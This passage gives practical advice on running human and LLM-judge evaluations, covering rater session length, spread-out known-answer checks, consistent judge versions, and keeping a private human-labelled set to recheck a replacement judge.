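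Sessions need a time limit, and the TOEFL experiment suggests two hours for similar work. Harder or more distressing material may need shorter sessions. Including items with known answers throughout a session, rather than only at the start, helps reveal when a rater's accuracy drops.

Raters should judge all the systems being compared in the same period, with the items shuffled together. If a new system is added months later, raters can relabel a sample of the old system's items alongside the new ones to show how much their standards have changed. The LLM judge should use the same model version and prompt for both systems.

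When the judge model changes, the project has to repeat part of the pilot. It can keep about 100 human-labelled items, including some of the rare bad ones, to check for shifts in the scores and rerun the replacement test. The items should stay private, since a model that saw them in training could pass without being a better judge. They also need replacing as the systems being judged improve, because a judge that could rank older answers may not be able to tell newer ones apart.
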